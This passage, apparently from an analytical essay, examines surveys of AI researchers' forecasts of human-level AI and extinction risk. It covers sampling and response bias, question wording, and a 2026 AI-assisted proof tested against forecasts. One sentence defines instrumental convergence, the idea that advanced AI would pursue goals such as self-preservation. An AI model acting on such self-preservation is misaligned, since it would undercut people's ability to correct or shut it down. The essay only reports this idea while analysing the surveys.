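The known skew in the sample is toward later dates for HLMI. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. Respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others, and AI Impacts puts their response rate at 84% of the average. They made up about 39% of the people in the paper's regional comparison, so they were probably about 46% of the people invited. Raising their weight by seven percentage points would make the average forecast earlier by 0.07 × 11 years,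 or a little under a year. They also gave higher probabilities of extinction, with a median of 10%, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's results slightly more alarming.

The wording of the question mattered far more. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of being feasible, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within a given number of years, which put the 50% point 34 years away. A similar question about automating all occupations, instead of all tasks, produced a date of 2116. The final figure also depends on the analysts' judgment, because they have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

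### Complaints about wording and funding

Critics often combine the charge of a biased sample with separate complaints about the questions and the funders, and Scientific American reported all three. The general question included an instruction to assume that HLMI would exist, which may seem loaded to someone who doubts that it ever will. But the direct extinction questions lacked that instruction, and their median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%.

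The question's wording is a bigger problem. Newspapers reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which people survive without power. Grace lists this among the survey's limitations and says that some respondents wrote about risks other than extinction. It is unknown how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and a higher response rate would not reveal it.

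Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and both also fund work on reducing risks from AI. Grace replies that such funding is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that about $100,000 of it went to respondents to reduce non-response bias. A reader may reasonably check the work more carefully because of who paid for it. But the charge of a biased sample requires that the people who answered differed from those who did not, and the funders' views do not show this.

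## Who counts as an AI expert: what other samples found

The sampling frame for AI Impacts' 2023 survey left out some people whom most readers would call AI experts, and a higher response rate would not have fixed this. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the survey left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI.

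AI Impacts' 2022 survey covered only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and its 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. When Grace and colleagues compared the old venues with the new ones, the forecasts for HLMI differed by about three months, and most forecasts for individual tasks differed by less than half a year. This suggests that opinions on timelines vary little between technical venues. But the comparison didn't cover risk, and because the added venues are technical too, it is weak evidence about what ethicists think.

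Still, leaving out the two ethics conferences could not have produced the headline figure by itself. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. To lower that share to half, AI Impacts would have had to add about 3,500 authors to its list of 21,800, and every one of them would have had to answer below 5%. The two conferences are much too small to supply that many. Some ethicists were on the list anyway. Mitchell received an invitation but did not take part, and told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work.

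Mitchell's objection applies more strongly to the word "expert." Researchers get into NeurIPS by doing good technical work, which does not require them to know how companies or governments would handle a dangerous system. A newspaper that describes the survey as the opinion of AI researchers describes the sampling frame fairly well, but one that calls the result expert opinion on human extinction has changed the target population to a group that nobody has a list of.

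### How the samples compare

Other surveyors have drawn their samples differently. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an honor for senior researchers. Grace and colleagues compare their results with those of a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others and a 2022 survey of language researchers by Julian Michael and others. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample and also describes a survey of AI scientists by Luye Bao and others.

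| Survey | Whom it invited | Respondents | Response rate | Finding on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Attendees of two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors | 170 | 31% | Mean chance of 18% for extremely bad outcomes |
| Etzioni, 2016 | AAAI Fellows | 80 | 41% | None, because it asked only about timing |
| Zhang and others, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | 20% | Median chance of 2% for extremely bad outcomes |
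| Michael and others, 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 | 5% | 36% found an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | Median chance of 5% for extremely bad outcomes |
| Bao and others, published 2025 | Corresponding authors of AI articles | 2,352 | 8% | 41% saw both high risks and high benefits |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 4% | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |

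Müller and Bostrom's results show how much estimates can depend on which group is surveyed. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, gave extremely bad outcomes a mean chance of 24%, while the 100 most cited authors gave them 8%. The conference supplied 72 of the 170 respondents, so the overall figure of 18% mostly reflects how many people came from each group. Müller and Bostrom also picked 28 non-respondents and pressed them to answer, to find out what non-respondents thought. Only three did, which is too few to reveal anything about the rest.

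Etzioni's poll, which had the highest response rate in the table, asked the Fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Two-thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never." Etzioni reported this under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, but the poll could not support that conclusion. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that it had not asked about a threat. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years could have been very worried about it.

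The 2019 survey is the closest thing to an independent check on ESPAI. Zhang's team invited authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022, and offered the same five kinds of outcome. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2% chance, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys in both 2016 and 2022. A change of opinion is unlikely to explain the difference, because researchers would have had to become less worried and then more worried again.

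The gap between 2% and 5% may reflect only a modest difference in the samples. With a median of 2%, at most half of the respondents could have answered 5% or more, compared with 58% in ESPAI 2023. A response ratio of about 1.4 could account for that difference, the same ratio that would push ESPAI's median below 5%. Wording may also have contributed, because Zhang's team defined HLMI as matching people at only about nine-tenths of paid tasks, and respondents may have thought such machines less dangerous. The 2019 result does not show which survey was skewed, but it is a good reason not to treat 5% as settled.

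### The largest survey

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is the most natural to cite against ESPAI, because it is larger and its main finding sounds very different. The team identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, and emailed a random 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024. This sampling frame is broader than ESPAI's and includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI, so it partly addresses Mitchell's objection.

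The team offered no payment. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey, but only 4.3% of those invited (4,260 people) are in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection, and their survey is at least as exposed to non-response bias as ESPAI.

The most common answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" was malicious use, with 11% of answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this finding as a corrective to the attention long-term risks receive. In answer to another question, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater.

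These results are compatible with ESPAI's. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and misinformation is already happening could sensibly name misinformation as the bigger worry. ESPAI's respondents ranked things similarly: 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven possible problems they were asked about. Most respondents also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

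The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because "alignment and control" (4% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1%) were separate categories. ESPAI's direct questions covered disempowerment and, in one version, the failure to control AI. Combining the three categories would give at most about 8%.

O'Donovan and colleagues' main complaint about ESPAI is that it asks researchers for probabilities, as if they had privileged access to the future. They think this hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. An open question is better for learning what researchers want policymakers to work on, but it cannot measure how likely they think extinction is, because it records only the first item on each person's list.

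### Smaller and self-selected groups

A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts helps explain why people interested in AI risk tend to be more concerned about it. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence." This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. People may have become worried by learning the arguments, or they may have sought out the arguments because they were already worried. If the second explanation is right, a survey that attracts well-read respondents will overstate the field's concern.

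Some groups are openly self-selected. In 2026, 59 people answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Their timelines seem to have varied much less than those of ESPAI's respondents. This could be partly because the question was about 90% of tasks, while ESPAI's was about all tasks. People who attend the same summit also probably agree more than people who publish at six large venues. Their answers are useful for learning what that community thinks, but they shouldn't be generalized to the whole field.

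More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In ESPAI 2023, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. Opinion may have shifted, given how much happened in those three years, but the difference could also come from the question or the sample. ESPAI did not offer stopping as an option, and a majority can come from a random sample of the field or from a few hundred worried volunteers. To judge the sample, a reader would need to know how the surveyors recruited people and how many declined.

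The date of a survey can matter a lot even when the wording stays the same. ESPAI's forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible about AI, but a gap of a few percentage points between surveys that asked different questions still means little.

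### Selection for optimism

Critics of ESPAI mostly worry that its respondents are too alarmed. The opposite worry is that AI researchers as a group are too optimistic about their field, because people who expect AI to achieve little are less likely to make a career of it. This bias would appear even if every AI researcher answered the survey, so it would not be a sampling error.

Researchers are more positive about AI than the public. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, fewer than 1% of researchers agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% in a 2023 survey of the British public. Bao's team classed 21% of AI scientists as positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public. The difference may reflect bias, but it could also reflect knowledge, since researchers see more of what the technology can do.

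Optimism about the speed of progress and optimism about its effects could distort estimates of risk in opposite directions. Researchers who overestimate the speed may worry too early about dangerous systems, while those who think too well of their field may underestimate the harm it could do.

The evidence that researchers overestimate the speed of AI progress is mixed. ESPAI asked about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and the predicted dates moved later for 15 of them, which suggests that the 2016 respondents had expected faster progress on those tasks. But the forecast for HLMI moved 14 years earlier over the same period. Many researchers are also skeptical of the promises made in their field. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an AAAI survey of 475 people in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, more people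 named hype than existential risk as their greatest worry.

### What researchers believe and what is true

Even a perfect sample shows only what the field believes, which may differ from what will happen. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Groups of experts can disagree so much that they cannot all be right. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. Even if both samples perfectly represented their groups, we still would not know which group to believe.

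Forecasts about AI in mathematics can be tested before 2100. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the Millennium Prize Problems. VentureBeat reported that ESPAI 2023's forecast for when AI could solve a problem of that kind was 27 years, or 2050, about four years earlier than the 2024 survey's date.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement, which describes discovering the proof while "working with Claude," Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs had accepted it, according to *An Anthropic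 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). OpenAI had already solved another Millennium problem, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September.

The Riemann proof does not quite meet ESPAI's definition, which required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans." MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the definition was also lenient, because it asked when the task would be feasible for a leading lab, which could be before anyone did it. The forecast of 2050 now looks much too late, although it was the date by which success was as likely as not, so respondents had allowed some chance of earlier success.

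A better sample would probably not have prevented this error. Even the 11-year gap between the HLMI forecasts of respondents who had studied in Asia and those of other respondents is less than half the 24 years between 2026 and 2050. People outside the survey also expected a longer wait. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

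The error in the mathematics forecast does not show whether researchers overestimate or underestimate extinction risk, because someone could be decades wrong about when HLMI will arrive and still be right about how dangerous it would be.
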